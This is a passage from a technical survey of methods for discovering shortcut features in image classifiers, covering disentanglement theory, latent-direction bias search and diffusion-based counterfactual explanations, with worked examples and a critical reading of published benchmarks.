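On the COVID-19 images, the top dimension changed both the patient's position and the look of the lungs. At one end the patient was close to the scanner, as in the positive images, and at the other the patient was far enough away for a black border to appear above and below. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the two changed together but argue that a judge can still recognise the shortcut.

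Two theoretical results explain why this kind of mixing is hard to avoid. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled images alone cannot determine a disentangled code. Take two independent properties, colour c and stroke thickness t, each with a standard normal distribution. Define

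u₁ = (c + t) / √2 and u₂ = (c − t) / √2.

The variables u₁ and u₂ are also independent and standard normal. A decoder that first converts them back to c and t produces the same pictures with the same frequencies as one that receives c and t directly. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two codes, yet a traversal along u₁ changes colour and thickness together. More generally, the theorem constructs infinitely many completely entangled alternatives for any set of two or more independent latent variables with a probability density.

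The rotated code can also cause a false suspicion. If colour predicts the label and thickness does not, u₁ still correlates with the label because it contains colour. The judge would see both properties change and might blame thickness.

The theorem doesn't rule out success in practice. A network's architecture and the structure of real images may favour the useful code, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that such preferences may be sufficient. Locatello and colleagues tested how reliable they are by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six settings for each, 50 random seeds and seven datasets. On average, the choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in the disentanglement scores. Method and setting together explained 59 per cent, and the rest came from the random seed. No quantity computed without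 labels, such as the reconstruction error, reliably identified the good models. Someone who gets a confusing traversal from one beta-VAE could therefore train another with a different seed, but would have no reliable way to choose between the two without labels.

All of this assumes that the properties are independent, but in a biased dataset they are not. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, showed that correlation makes the problem worse. For example, foot length and body height are correlated, but a VAE assumes that its latent dimensions are independent, so a code with one dimension for each would generate tall people with small feet far too often. They proved that if the true properties are correlated and the model's latent dimensions are independent, the model can match the data perfectly only if its code is entangled.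 Training therefore favours an entangled code when the properties are correlated, whereas it simply does not penalise one when they are independent.

The entangled code may represent the sum of position and lung appearance. Suppose each has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Their sum divided by √2 then has variance 1.9, and their difference divided by √2 has variance 0.1. These two combinations are uncorrelated, so they suit a VAE well, and the first contains 95 per cent of the total variance. It also correlates strongly with the diagnosis, so it would be at the top of Müller and colleagues' list. Its traversal would show position and lungs changing together, as theirs did.

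Träuble and colleagues found this pattern in experiments with 4,260 models. In one dataset of artificial scenes, they correlated object size with viewing angle. Even the best-scoring of 180 models mixed the two. One of its dimensions followed the main line of the correlation, and another covered the smaller variation across it. However, the decoders could still draw combinations of properties that were missing from the training data, which suggests that a decoder could draw a blue 7 without having been trained on one.

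The result supports Yang and colleagues' explanation of why raising the KL weight harmed Chroma-VAE. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that labels do not automatically solve the problem either, because no code can place correlated properties in independent parts even when training uses labels for all of them. It proposes making the parts independent only conditional on the attribute's value, which is unavailable when the bias is unknown. Träuble and colleagues' remedies are a few labels after training, or pairs of images that differ in only some properties, such as neighbouring video frames. Pairs are more practical here because nobody has to name the properties.

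*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) presents a newer method that may need neither. It trains a model so that mixing parts of different codes yields valid pictures, and it does not penalise correlation between the parts. With one to three correlated pairs of properties, a common disentanglement score fell only from 0.837 to about 0.80. The paper describes the correlation as 0.1 but also writes it as σ = 0.1. In Träuble and colleagues' notation a small σ means a strong correlation, so it is unclear whether the test used a weak correlation or a strong one.

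### A direction that moves a given classifier

To learn what a particular classifier uses, the search has to involve its predictions. *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers* (2024) looks for latent dimensions that separate the images a classifier gets right from those it gets wrong, and demonstrates this on corrupted MNIST digits. Li and Xu (2021), in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, look for a direction along which the classifier's output changes as much as possible.

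They keep both the classifier and the generator fixed, and the direction need not match any single dimension of the code. They represent the unknown bias attribute by a hyperplane, the many-dimensional equivalent of a dividing line, with the normal vector w_b and the offset o_b. One side might hold the codes of young faces and the other those of old ones. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a random latent code z and project it onto the hyperplane: z₀ = z − (w_b · z + o_b) w_b / ‖w_b‖².
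2. Take N evenly spaced steps α_i along the normal vector and decode the codes z₀ + α_i w_b / ‖w_b‖.
3. Give the N pictures to the classifier and record its outputs P₁ to P_N for the target attribute, the one it is supposed to predict.
4. Adjust w_b and o_b to reduce the loss.

The total variation loss is

L_V = −ln [ (1/(N − 1)) Σ_i |P_{i+1} − P_i| ].

Suppose a traversal has five pictures and the classifier's outputs are 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.20. The changes are 0.05, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.20, their mean is 0.1875, and the loss is −ln 0.1875, or 1.67. A direction with almost no effect on the classifier's output would have a mean change near zero and a very high loss.

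When the output moves steadily one way, the sum of the changes depends only on the first and last values, here 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. Since the output lies between 0 and 1, the mean change across five pictures is then at most 0.25 and the loss at least 1.39. If the outputs alternated between 0.95 and 0.20, the mean change would be 0.75 and the loss only 0.29. The loss is therefore lower for a direction along which the output repeatedly rises and falls, which is probably harder for a viewer to interpret than a steady change.

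Li and Xu optimise one direction over many random codes. Because the direction has to work for all of them, a quirk of one image should contribute little to it. A perturbation for a single image lacks this safeguard.

The loss has an obvious wrong solution. The output of a gender classifier changes most when a face turns from male to female, which is what the classifier is meant to detect. Li and Xu therefore add an orthogonalisation penalty,

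L_⊥ = w_b · w_t + Σ_k w_b · w_k,

and minimise L_V + λL_⊥. Here w_t is the direction of the target attribute, and the w_k are those of attributes that the user already knows about and wants to exclude. Finding these directions takes labelled examples, but none for the unknown bias. As printed, the penalty has no absolute value or square, so pointing exactly against w_t would lower it even more than being at right angles to it. That would change the same attribute in reverse. The results suggest that the experiments avoided this, since the directions they found were close to right angles.

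The penalty can also hinder the search. If the generator learned from correlated data, the directions for hair length and gender may be similar. If their cosine is 0.8, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones, a direction perpendicular to gender can have a cosine of at most 0.6 with hair length. Li and Xu respond that their penalty is only soft. In their trials, a strict constraint failed to find the bias attribute.

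### Planted biases

To test the method, they trained classifiers on deliberately skewed versions of two datasets, SmallNORB (photographs of toys) and dSprites (simple shapes). In skewed dSprites, for example, large hearts might be more common than large squares. The bias attribute agreed with the target in 90 per cent of the training images. As generators, they used five kinds of VAE, each with a 10-number code.

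Li and Xu report 480 settings, each a combination of target attribute, bias attribute and generator. SmallNORB's four attributes allow 12 pairs of target and bias attributes and dSprites' five allow 20, so five generators give 160 combinations. Their published percentages fit 60 settings on SmallNORB and 100 on dSprites. The figure of 480 may count each of the three methods they compared separately.

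One competing method selects the VAE dimension that changes the classifier's output most, after discarding the dimension closest to the target attribute. The other, the Hessian penalty, searches for directions that change the image independently of each other. The table shows mean values. The cosines are absolute values, and the last column is the change in the classifier's output per step.

| Images and generator's training data | Direction | Cosine with true bias | Cosine with target | Mean change per step |
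|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNORB, balanced | Single VAE dimension | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| SmallNORB, balanced | Hessian penalty | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| SmallNORB, balanced | Li and Xu | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| SmallNORB, balanced | True bias | – | – | 0.06 |
| SmallNORB, skewed | Single VAE dimension | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| SmallNORB, skewed | Hessian penalty | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| SmallNORB, skewed | Li and Xu | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
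| SmallNORB, skewed | True bias | – | – | 0.02 |
| dSprites, balanced | Single VAE dimension | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| dSprites, balanced | Hessian penalty | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| dSprites, balanced | Li and Xu | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| dSprites, balanced | True bias | – | – | 0.03 |

Li and Xu judge the methods mainly by the difference between the two cosines. Their own method does best on this measure, scoring 0.12 on balanced SmallNORB and 0.05 on dSprites, and they conclude that it accurately discovers the bias attribute.

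A comparison with chance weakens that conclusion. In d dimensions, the mean absolute cosine between a fixed direction and a random one is

Γ(d/2) / ( √π Γ((d + 1)/2) ),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. For d = 10 this is about 0.26. The cosine of 0.23 with the true bias on SmallNORB is therefore no better than a random guess, and the 0.17 on dSprites is worse. The advantage lies in the other column, where a random direction would again score 0.26 and Li and Xu's directions score 0.10 and 0.13. The method succeeds in avoiding the target attribute, which is what the penalty asks for. Removing the penalty on SmallNORB raised the cosine with the target to 0.27 and hardly changed the cosine with the bias, which was 0.25. Li and Xu suggest that the Hessian penalty finds an average of the bias and the target, but both of its cosines are also close to chance.

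The strength of the bias made little difference. When the biased attribute agreed with the target in 99 per cent of the training images, the cosine between the direction found and the true bias direction was 0.25. At 75 per cent agreement it was 0.23. This difference is small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.19 across settings, so it gives little support to Li and Xu's interpretation that stronger biases are easier to find. If the search were finding the planted bias, the cosine should have increased far more with the strength of the bias.

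These cosines may understate how clearly the traversals show the bias to a viewer. A VAE can leave some of its dimensions unused, and a component along an unused dimension lowers the cosine without changing the picture. In the dSprites example that Li and Xu show, the target is horizontal position and the planted bias is shape. Their traversal turns a heart into an ellipse, as it should, although its cosine with the true bias is only 0.05. They chose the example at random, but one traversal per dataset is too few to tell how often traversals show the right bias.

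The directions Li and Xu found also changed the classifier's output more than the true bias did, by 0.13 per step against 0.06 on SmallNORB and by 0.07 against 0.03 on dSprites. They attribute this to leftover target attribute in the traversals, which makes two properties change at once. The output may also have risen and fallen repeatedly. Each traversal had 20 pictures, so an output between 0 and 1 that moved steadily in one direction could change by at most 1/19, or 0.053, per step on average. A mean of 0.13 would require the output to change direction more than once, unless outputs for continuous targets such as the viewing angle have a wider range. In either case, the true bias is not the direction with the lowest loss, so better optimisation would not bring the search closer to it.

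In most of these experiments the generator had learned from balanced data, in which target and bias were independent. Someone looking for an unknown bias is unlikely to have such data, so Li and Xu retrained the SmallNORB generators on data skewed in the same way as the classifier's. Their method kept its lead and its cosines hardly changed, while the single VAE dimensions got worse. A cosine of 0.24 is again about what chance would give, so the experiment mainly shows that the method can still avoid the target, although Li and Xu see it as proof that the method still predicts the bias accurately. The directions it found again changed the classifier's output more than the true bias did, by 0.09 per step compared with 0.02.

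### Faces, rooms and ten viewers

In their face experiments, Li and Xu examined gender classifiers trained on CelebA and on FFHQ, another collection of portraits. Two StyleGANs, GAN generators with a 512-number code, generated the images. Nobody had deliberately added a bias, so Li and Xu measured how much age, smile, glasses and pose each changed the classifiers' outputs and treated pose, which had the strongest effect, as the correct answer.

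In 512 dimensions, a random direction has a mean absolute cosine of about 0.035. The four combinations of classifier and generator gave 0.05, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.28. The 0.28, from the FFHQ classifier and the generator trained on CelebA portraits, is far beyond chance. A random direction would reach 0.05 about one time in four and 0.07 about one time in nine, so the other three values are weak evidence. Pose is also only the strongest of four named candidates. The discovered directions moved the classifiers by 0.11 or 0.12 per step, compared with 0.06 to 0.10 for pose, and some of that difference could be a real bias that nobody had named.

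The researchers then used the penalty to exclude age, glasses, pose and smile. The traversals now changed the lighting, or made men bald and shortened women's hair. Some of the effects were small. In one case, the output fell from 1.00 to 0.90. Li and Xu argue that such a change still matters, for example when a system ranks images by the classifier's output.

For objects and scenes, each generator produced images of only one category, so the researchers left out the penalty. They report that the output of standard classifiers varied with the shade of a cat's fur, whether a tower was the Eiffel Tower, the layout of a conference room, the number of beds in a bedroom and the buildings behind a bridge. Few people would have thought to test for these attributes, though not all of them are necessarily biases. The number of beds shouldn't affect whether a room is classified as a bedroom, but a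 classifier may reasonably be more confident that a building is a tower when it looks more like a typical one.

In a user study, ten people named the most noticeable change in 40 face traversals and 40 traversals of other images, or answered that they couldn't tell. They didn't know which method had produced each traversal. For the faces, the most common answer was an attribute outside the excluded four in three of the four combinations. In one of these, baldness or hair length made up 68 per cent of the answers. In the fourth combination, people most often named age, which the penalty was supposed to exclude, followed by skin tone with 36 per cent. For cats, towers, conference rooms and bedrooms, most answers matched the attributes Li and Xu had named. When people saw the Hessian penalty's traversals of these images, their answers were scattered or they couldn't tell what had changed.

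This is better evidence that people can interpret the pictures than Vandenhirtz and colleagues offer for their perturbations, because the viewers had to name the change themselves. But their agreement doesn't show that the named attribute changed the classifier's output. If lighting and beards change together, as they did in one of the face traversals, viewers asked to name only the most noticeable change may all choose lighting even if the classifier responds to the beard.

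Li and Xu acknowledge this entanglement as a limitation and suggest excluding the beard direction too, which requires someone to notice it first. They add that the method finds only one bias attribute at a time, and only attributes that the generator's training images cover. The choice of latent space also mattered, since they found hair length in StyleGAN's intermediate code, where properties are easier to separate, but not in the random code that the generator starts from.

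### Making a classifier less sensitive to shortcut dimensions

The method of Pal and colleagues in *Shortcut Invariance*, called SITAR, uses latent dimensions to train a more robust classifier and needs no human judge. It scores each dimension of a beta-VAE by the size of its correlation with the label,

v_j = |corr(μ_j, y)|,

on the assumption that shortcut dimensions correlate more strongly than the others. During training it adds random noise to the code in proportion to this score:

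z̄_j = z_j + α v_j e_j,

where e_j is a standard normal draw and α sets the overall strength. The classifier has to predict the label from the noisy code, and a second loss penalises any difference between its outputs for the noisy and the clean code.

For a linear classifier with weights w_j, the mean squared change in the score due to the noise is α² Σ v_j² w_j². In Pal and colleagues' two-class Colored MNIST, the colour dimension had a correlation of about 0.72. A dimension with a correlation of 0.18 would receive a quarter as much noise, so the same weight would add a sixteenth as much to the mean squared change. The classifier can still use colour, but the penalty for using shape is smaller. Pal and colleagues derive a similar penalty for nonlinear classifiers when the noise is small.

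On the test set with reversed colours, SITAR scored between 69.9 and 71.5 per cent at every shortcut strength tested. It scored 70.3 per cent even when colour predicted the training labels perfectly, where ordinary training and Learning from Failure had failed completely. With no shortcut, it scored 69.9 per cent, about four points below ordinary training. Adding equal noise in all dimensions brought no improvement.

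Without conflicting images, worst-group accuracy for blond hair in CelebA was 58.88 per cent, about four and a half points above Chroma-VAE. On Waterbirds it was only 31.04 per cent. Pal and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of disentangling a whole background, although Müller and colleagues had found the background among their top three dimensions. A person can recognise a changing background in a traversal even if several other dimensions also contain traces of it, but a classifier can learn from those traces.

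SITAR depends on disentanglement, which the theoretical results call into question. When β was small, the correlation with the label spread over many dimensions and accuracy on reversed colours fell to about 10 per cent. Colored MNIST also suits the method's assumption well. When colour agrees with 90 per cent of the labels, it predicts them better than shape does, and it takes up one dimension while shape takes up several. In the lemon photographs, brown patches might correlate with quality as strongly as the zoom does. SITAR would then add as much noise to the patches, which are a valid feature, as to the zoom, which is a shortcut, but a person looking at the traversals could tell them apart.

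## Finding shortcuts with GAN and diffusion decoders

Small VAEs produce blurry images, which can show a lemon coming closer to the camera but probably not a faint watermark or a change in skin texture. GANs and diffusion models produce sharp images of faces, vehicles and tissue slides, so they can show many more kinds of shortcut. They can also add sharp details that the classifier doesn't use, which a viewer can't dismiss as blur. Methods with such decoders therefore differ mainly in how they limit what the decoder may change.

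### DiVE: several different changes to one picture

Removing the smile from a picture will usually change a smile classifier's prediction, but this doesn't help a developer find bias. Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021) call this a trivial explanation in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*. Their method, DiVE, looks for several different changes to the same picture, in the hope that some alter something other than the smile. DiVE still uses a VAE, but methods with stronger decoders face the same problem.

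DiVE encodes a picture x as z, adds n separate perturbations ε_1 to ε_n, and decodes each z + ε_i into a picture x̃_i. Gradient descent then minimises

Σ_i L_CF(ε_i) + λ Σ_i ( ‖x − x̃_i‖₁ + γ ‖ε_i‖₁ ) + α √( Σ_{i≠j} cos²(ε_i, ε_j) ).

L_CF is the cross-entropy between the classifier's prediction for x̃_i and the prediction the user wants. The second term keeps the picture and the code close to the original, measuring distance as a sum of absolute differences. The third term is zero when the perturbations are all at right angles, and it grows as they become more alike.

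A penalty on the absolute values of the changes favours changing few dimensions. In the DeepFool example with w = (3, 4) and a score of 8, the shortest step changed the two numbers by 0.96 and 1.28. Minimising the sum of absolute changes instead changes only the second number, by 2. But this method picks the number with the larger weight, which in that example held the trace of shape and not the colour.

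Even perturbations at right angles may all alter the smile, because several latent dimensions can share it. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore estimate each dimension's influence on the classifier with the Fisher information matrix. For a classifier with two answers, it works out as

F = average of p(1 − p) g gᵀ,

where p is the classifier's probability for one answer and g is the gradient of ln(p / (1 − p)) with respect to the code. With g = (3, 4) and p = 0.5, the diagonal entries are 2.25 and 4, so the second dimension has more influence. The off-diagonal entry of 3 indicates that the two act together. The most elaborate version of DiVE groups dimensions that act together and confines each perturbation to one group. If one group holds everything about the smile, the other perturbations have to flip the answer in some other way. In one of the published examples, the most influential dimensions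 concern hair. Some of the decoded pictures flip the classifier although the man in them is still bald, which points to a weakness in the classifier.

Rodríguez and colleagues assume that the most influential dimensions encode the property the classifier is meant to use. This assumption suits a mostly sound classifier with a small bias. But if a classifier relies on the colour of digits, colour would be among the most influential dimensions, and a user who ignored those dimensions as trivial would miss the bias.

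DiVE does not require users to name the bias in advance. Its VAE can also be trained on different images than the classifier, such as a dataset in which the bias is weaker.

DiVE's VAE limits the quality of its pictures, however. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the network features of two sets of images, and is lower when the sets look more alike. In *FiRe*, Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) report an FID of 107.0 for DiVE and 1.98 for their own diffusion method when changing smiles in portraits of 256 by 256 pixels. Accuracy in recognising the original person was 35.7 per cent for DiVE's portraits and 100 per cent for theirs. DiVE reached 97.3 per cent on portraits of half that width, so its VAE fails mainly on larger pictures.

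### StylEx: a GAN trained around one classifier

Li and Xu searched pretrained StyleGANs, whose codes may lack a direction for some detail that matters to a particular classifier. *Explaining in Style*, by Lang and colleagues, introduced StylEx, which trains a StyleGAN around a fixed classifier. An encoder turns each image into a code, and the generator rebuilds the image from this code and the classifier's output. The training loss rewards rebuilt images that a discriminator classifies as real and that match the originals. It also penalises any difference between the classifier's outputs for the original and rebuilt images. The generator therefore has to keep even small details that affect the classifier.

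StylEx then perturbs one style coordinate at a time. Style coordinates are numbers that adjust individual channels inside the generator, and many of them control a single visible property. StylEx searches for the coordinates that change the classifier's output most across many images. Changing only one coordinate should leave most of the picture as it was. For a classifier of cats and dogs, one of the top coordinates opened and closed the animal's mouth. Dogs probably pant in more photographs than cats do, though an open mouth doesn't define a dog.

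With StylEx, the user doesn't have to name the bias beforehand, but has to recognise what each coordinate changes. StylEx measures each coordinate's effect on the classifier, whereas Müller and colleagues rank VAE dimensions by their correlation with the label. StylEx also requires training a new GAN for every classifier.

### Why classifier gradients fail on noisy pictures

A diffusion model edits a photograph by adding noise to it and then removing the noise in steps. The noisy picture is

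x_t = √a x₀ + √(1 − a) ε,

where x₀ is the photograph, ε is random noise and a falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. More noise gives the model more freedom and preserves less of the original. To steer the result towards another class, one can add the classifier's gradient at each step. But the classifier has learned only from clean pictures. When half of a picture is noise, the gradient may lead to an adversarial pattern instead of a visible change.

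Training a new classifier on noisy pictures would solve this, but the results would then explain the new classifier. A better option is to estimate the clean picture and give that to the original classifier. If ε̂ is the diffusion model's estimate of the noise, a single step gives

x̂₀ = ( x_t − √(1 − a) ε̂ ) / √a.

Any error in ε̂ enters the estimated picture multiplied by √((1 − a)/a). This factor is 1 at a = 0.5, 3 at a = 0.1 and about 10 at a = 0.01, so the classifier receives poor pictures while the noise is strong. FastDiME uses these pictures anyway, while DiME runs the denoising to its end at every stage. With 60 stages, this takes 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 steps, close to the about 1,800 per picture given in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*.

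### ACE: from an adversarial attack to a visible edit

Adversarial counterfactual explanations (ACE), which Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie proposed in 2023, start from an attack on the pixels. ACE gradually changes the picture x′. Before x′ reaches the classifier f, a diffusion model adds a moderate amount of noise to it and removes the noise again. With D for this treatment, y for the target class and d for the distance between pixel values, the attack minimises

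L( f(D(x′)), y ) + λ d(x′, x).

A scattered adversarial pattern looks like noise, so the diffusion model removes much of it. Only changes that survive this denoising can lower the loss. ACE then restores the original pixels wherever the image changed little.

ACE needs a target class, but the user doesn't have to name the bias. It partly exposed the planted copyright tag described earlier, but its distance penalty discourages changes that fill the picture. In their 2025 benchmark, Bender and colleagues measured how often each method changed the classifier's dominant feature, as a percentage of how often that feature actually prevailed. On tissue images with a planted link between hospital and diagnosis, ACE scored 12.8 per cent and their own method, SCE, scored 64.8 per cent. They report that ACE, DiME and FastDiME sometimes change features that cover fewer pixels instead. These methods can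 therefore easily miss a bias that involves the background or a stain.

ACE is also slow, because every step of the attack has to pass its gradient back through the whole denoising process.

### Filtering the gradient in latent diffusion

*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Farid, Schrodi and colleagues, 2023) uses a diffusion model that works on a compressed code, which a separate decoder turns into a picture. When the researchers followed the classifier's gradient in this compressed space without the diffusion model, they got only imperceptible, adversarial changes. This fits Zaher and colleagues' warning about latent codes.

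The LDCE method estimates the clean picture in one step and then filters the classifier's gradient. The diffusion model can denoise with or without a class name or text prompt, and the difference between the two results points towards the class. At each position in the code, LDCE measures the angle between this direction and the classifier's gradient, and sets the gradient to zero where the angle exceeds a threshold. A penalty on pixel differences keeps the picture close to the original. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of animals and objects, the filter improved the FID from 21.70 to 14.03 but reduced the flip rate from 98.4 to 83.1 per cent. In a speed test, LDCE took 156 seconds for four pictures, while ACE took 184 seconds for one.

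The filter may also hide shortcuts. A diffusion model trained on captioned photographs probably associates rail tracks with trains, so the filter would keep changes to the tracks. But the model is unlikely to associate a hospital's scanner marking with pneumonia, so the filter might remove the change that would expose that shortcut.

LDCE did find weaknesses that nobody had planted or named. Farid and colleagues applied it to photographs that a standard ImageNet network had misclassified, editing each one towards its true class. The edit gave a young bald eagle a white head. White heads predict the label in photographs of adult birds but don't define the species, so relying on them fits the definition of a shortcut. Other edited pictures suggested that the network mistakes painted wooden spoons for maracas and closed-toe sandals for running shoes. The researchers tested these findings on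 50 photographs from the internet. The network misclassified 88 per cent of the eagles, 74 per cent of the spoons and 48 per cent of the sandals.

### FiRe: refinement at a fixed noise level

FiRe doesn't move from high to low noise at all. It mixes 60 per cent of the picture with 40 per cent noise and then adjusts this mixture up to 15 times at the same noise level. After each adjustment, another network predicts the clean picture in a single pass, and the classifier's gradient on that picture determines the next adjustment. After the first step, the step size is

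η_k = η × k/(K − 1) × (P − p)/P,

where k is the step number, K = 15, p is the classifier's probability for the target class and P = 0.85. At k = 7 and p = 0.425, for example, the step is a quarter of η. FiRe stops once p reaches 0.85, which lies beyond the decision boundary but leaves little room for further changes.

To keep the rest of the picture unchanged, FiRe allows changes only where the classifier's gradient is strongest. It selects the top 5 per cent of pixels for smiles, 12 per cent for age and 20 per cent for pacemakers in chest X-rays. It then keeps the largest connected patch and widens it slightly. A patch from an earlier step remains editable, so that a half-finished edit can continue.

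On smaller portraits, FiRe flipped the classifier's answer about smiling every time and changed an average of 1.71 facial attributes per portrait, while two versions of ACE changed 2.77 to 2.94. It produced 1,000 pictures in 6.37 minutes, or about 0.4 seconds each, three times as fast as the strongest recent method in Zeng and colleagues' comparison. That time excludes training the network that predicts clean pictures, which takes 8.5 to 20.4 hours for each dataset.

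We can learn little about unknown shortcuts from these results. A mouth or a pacemaker fits into one patch, but a shortcut in the lighting, or in two separate places, does not. The percentage of pixels also depends on the task, and someone who doesn't know the shortcut can't tell how large it is. FiRe can run without anyone naming the bias, but its settings suit features whose size is known.

### C-VCE: concepts inside the diffusion model

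The method in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, called C-VCE, avoids steering by a classifier's gradient. Its denoising network contains a layer of named concepts, such as "smiling" and "young". A user switches a concept on or off, and the network denoises the picture's compressed code accordingly. A classifier's gradient only determines where the change may happen. Elsewhere, another term pulls the code back towards the original:

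( x_t − √a x̂ ) / √(1 − a),

where x̂ is the original code. This treats any departure from the original as noise to remove. For smiles in portraits, C-VCE had a flip rate of 97.9 per cent and a mean pixel difference of 0.0156. L-DVCE, a method guided by classifier gradients, flipped 99.8 per cent with a difference of 0.0227. C-VCE still needs a long series of denoising steps for each picture, and its creators name this slowness as a limitation.

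C-VCE's concepts need names and labelled training images, so it can test a suspected shortcut but can't find one that nobody has thought of. When used to add beards to women, C-VCE flipped the answer in only 1.27 per cent of cases, compared with 74.83 per cent for L-DVCE. The researchers present this as faithfulness to the training data, in which bearded women are rare. But a developer needs bias-conflicting images, such as bearded women, to find out whether a beard detector relies on gender. L-DVCE did draw the beards, though they looked pasted on.

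Switching on the male concept shows the same dependence on the data. C-VCE removed makeup but kept long hair, because the training set contains men with long hair. The change in makeup comes from correlations that the generative model learned, but a viewer might conclude that the classifier responds to makeup.

### DiDAE: edits without gradients

A diffusion autoencoder gives its decoder two codes. A compact one describes the content of the picture, and a noise code holds the remaining detail. For the compact code, Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, use an existing foundation model such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures with captions. They leave this encoder unchanged and train only the decoder. Their method, DiDAE, edits a photograph in four steps:

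1. Encode the photograph as z with the foundation model.
2. Run the diffusion process backwards to find a noise code that, together with z, reproduces the photograph.
3. Move z along one direction v.
4. Decode the new z with the old noise code.

The unchanged noise code keeps the new picture close to the original. In the January 2026 version, a linear function w · z approximates the classifier's score, and the step along v is

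δ = −2 (w · z) / (w · v).

This is twice the distance to the boundary along v, so the score changes sign but keeps its size. If the score is 8 and w · v is 3, the code moves by −5.33. If w · v is only 0.1, the code moves by −160, probably far outside anything the encoder produces. The October version avoids such large steps by staying within the observed range.

DiDAE can take its directions from attribute labels, but only if someone has already listed the bias attribute. Without labels, it uses the directions of greatest variance, so nobody has to name the bias. On Square, these directions separated the square's brightness from the background's brightness, which is the shortcut. But they mixed the square's horizontal and vertical positions, much like the rotated codes in Locatello and colleagues' theorem. This mixing made little difference to correcting the classifier, with a gain of 78.2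 per cent without labels and 79.2 per cent with them.

DiDAE is very fast because it needs no gradients. In January it produced about 64 pictures per second on Square, while SCE produced about one every 50 seconds. But SCE was more reliable. A second network confirmed 36.0 per cent of its attempts as flips, against 17.5 per cent for DiDAE. In the October benchmark, these figures were 92.1 per cent for SCE and 81.9 per cent for DiDAE. That benchmark counts the better of two attempts per picture and uses a more exact way of finding the noise code, so the increase doesn't come only from better edits.

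### Measures of counterfactual quality

The flip rate alone is a poor guide because it also counts adversarial changes. Bender and colleagues therefore use the non-adversarial flip rate, the percentage of pictures that flip the predictions of both the original classifier and the second network that imitates it. For DiME on the portraits with a copyright tag, this rate is about 11 per cent.

Closeness usually means a small pixel difference, a high similarity between network features or, for portraits, a recognisable person. Bender and colleagues leave such scores out of their 2026 benchmark because many faint changes spread over the whole picture would do well on them. They measure sparsity instead. A network called the oracle estimates a few known properties of each picture, and Δ is the change in these estimates. With d properties, the score is

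( √d − ‖Δ‖₁ / ‖Δ‖₂ ) / ( √d − 1 ).

The score is 1 if only one property changes and 0 if all change equally. If the two numbers in the DeepFool example were the oracle's properties, the shortest step, (−0.96, −1.28), would score only 0.03.

Diversity compares two pictures made from the same original:

1 − cos(Δ₁, Δ₂).

Two pictures score 0 for diversity if they change the same properties in the same proportions, and 1 if, for example, one changes only hair colour and the other only gender. Diversity matters for finding unknown shortcuts because the first picture may show only the signal attribute. SCE produces diverse pictures by blocking changes it has already made to the same original. In the 2025 tests, removing this block reduced its diversity on Square from 95.5 to 7.4 per cent.

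The table shows results from the October 2026 benchmark. For the portraits, the classifier must recognise blond hair, and gender predicts the label in 98 per cent of the training images. For the tissue slides, it must recognise tumours, and the hospital predicts the label perfectly. Confirmed flips and diversity are percentages, and speed is in images per second on one graphics processor. DAE is the ordinary diffusion autoencoder mentioned earlier.

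| Method | Portraits: confirmed flips | Portraits: diversity | Portraits: speed | Tissue: confirmed flips | Tissue: diversity | Tissue: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 53.6 | 0.0 | 15.6 | 41.8 | 0.0 | 1.07 |
| DiME | 19.5 | 25.0 | 0.02 | 49.5 | 2.3 | 0.02 |
| ACE | 25.0 | 20.1 | 0.03 | 19.0 | 1.1 | 0.03 |
| FastDiME | 8.4 | 29.1 | 1.5 | 34.6 | 5.1 | 0.43 |
| SCE | 96.5 | 22.8 | 0.02 | 43.0 | 0.0 | 0.02 |
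| DiDAE | 58.9 | 71.8 | 14.3 | 58.3 | 7.9 | 0.35 |

At these speeds, 1,000 portraits take about 70 seconds with DiDAE and 14 hours with SCE. SCE has by far the most confirmed flips on portraits, but Bender and colleagues found that it often added masks and textures over the faces. Such patterns can fool both networks, so even a confirmed flip may not show anything a person could name.

DiDAE has a lower flip rate on portraits partly because it changes one property at a time. The classifier relies on both hair colour and gender. If only the hair changes, gender is still evidence for the old answer, and Bender and colleagues compare the outcome to a coin toss. A picture can therefore be a good test of a single property even if it doesn't flip the answer.

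The diversity scores favour DiDAE on portraits because its directions and the oracle both come from the same labels for hair colour and gender. On tissue, where DiDAE used directions learned without labels, its diversity was only 7.9 per cent, and no other method did better. A second picture of the same slide therefore rarely showed anything new.

The gain from retraining on the pictures is harder to achieve with meaningless patterns. On portraits, DiDAE led with 35.5 per cent to SCE's 23.4. On tissue, DiDAE averaged 35.0 per cent with a standard deviation of 10.0, while SCE reached 22.2 in a single run. On Square, SCE led with 90.6 per cent to DiDAE's 77.0. In these tests, a classifier trained on unbiased data selected which pictures to use, so the gains show that the pictures contain useful information, but not that a person would recognise the shortcut.

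### A planted water jet and unplanted rail tracks

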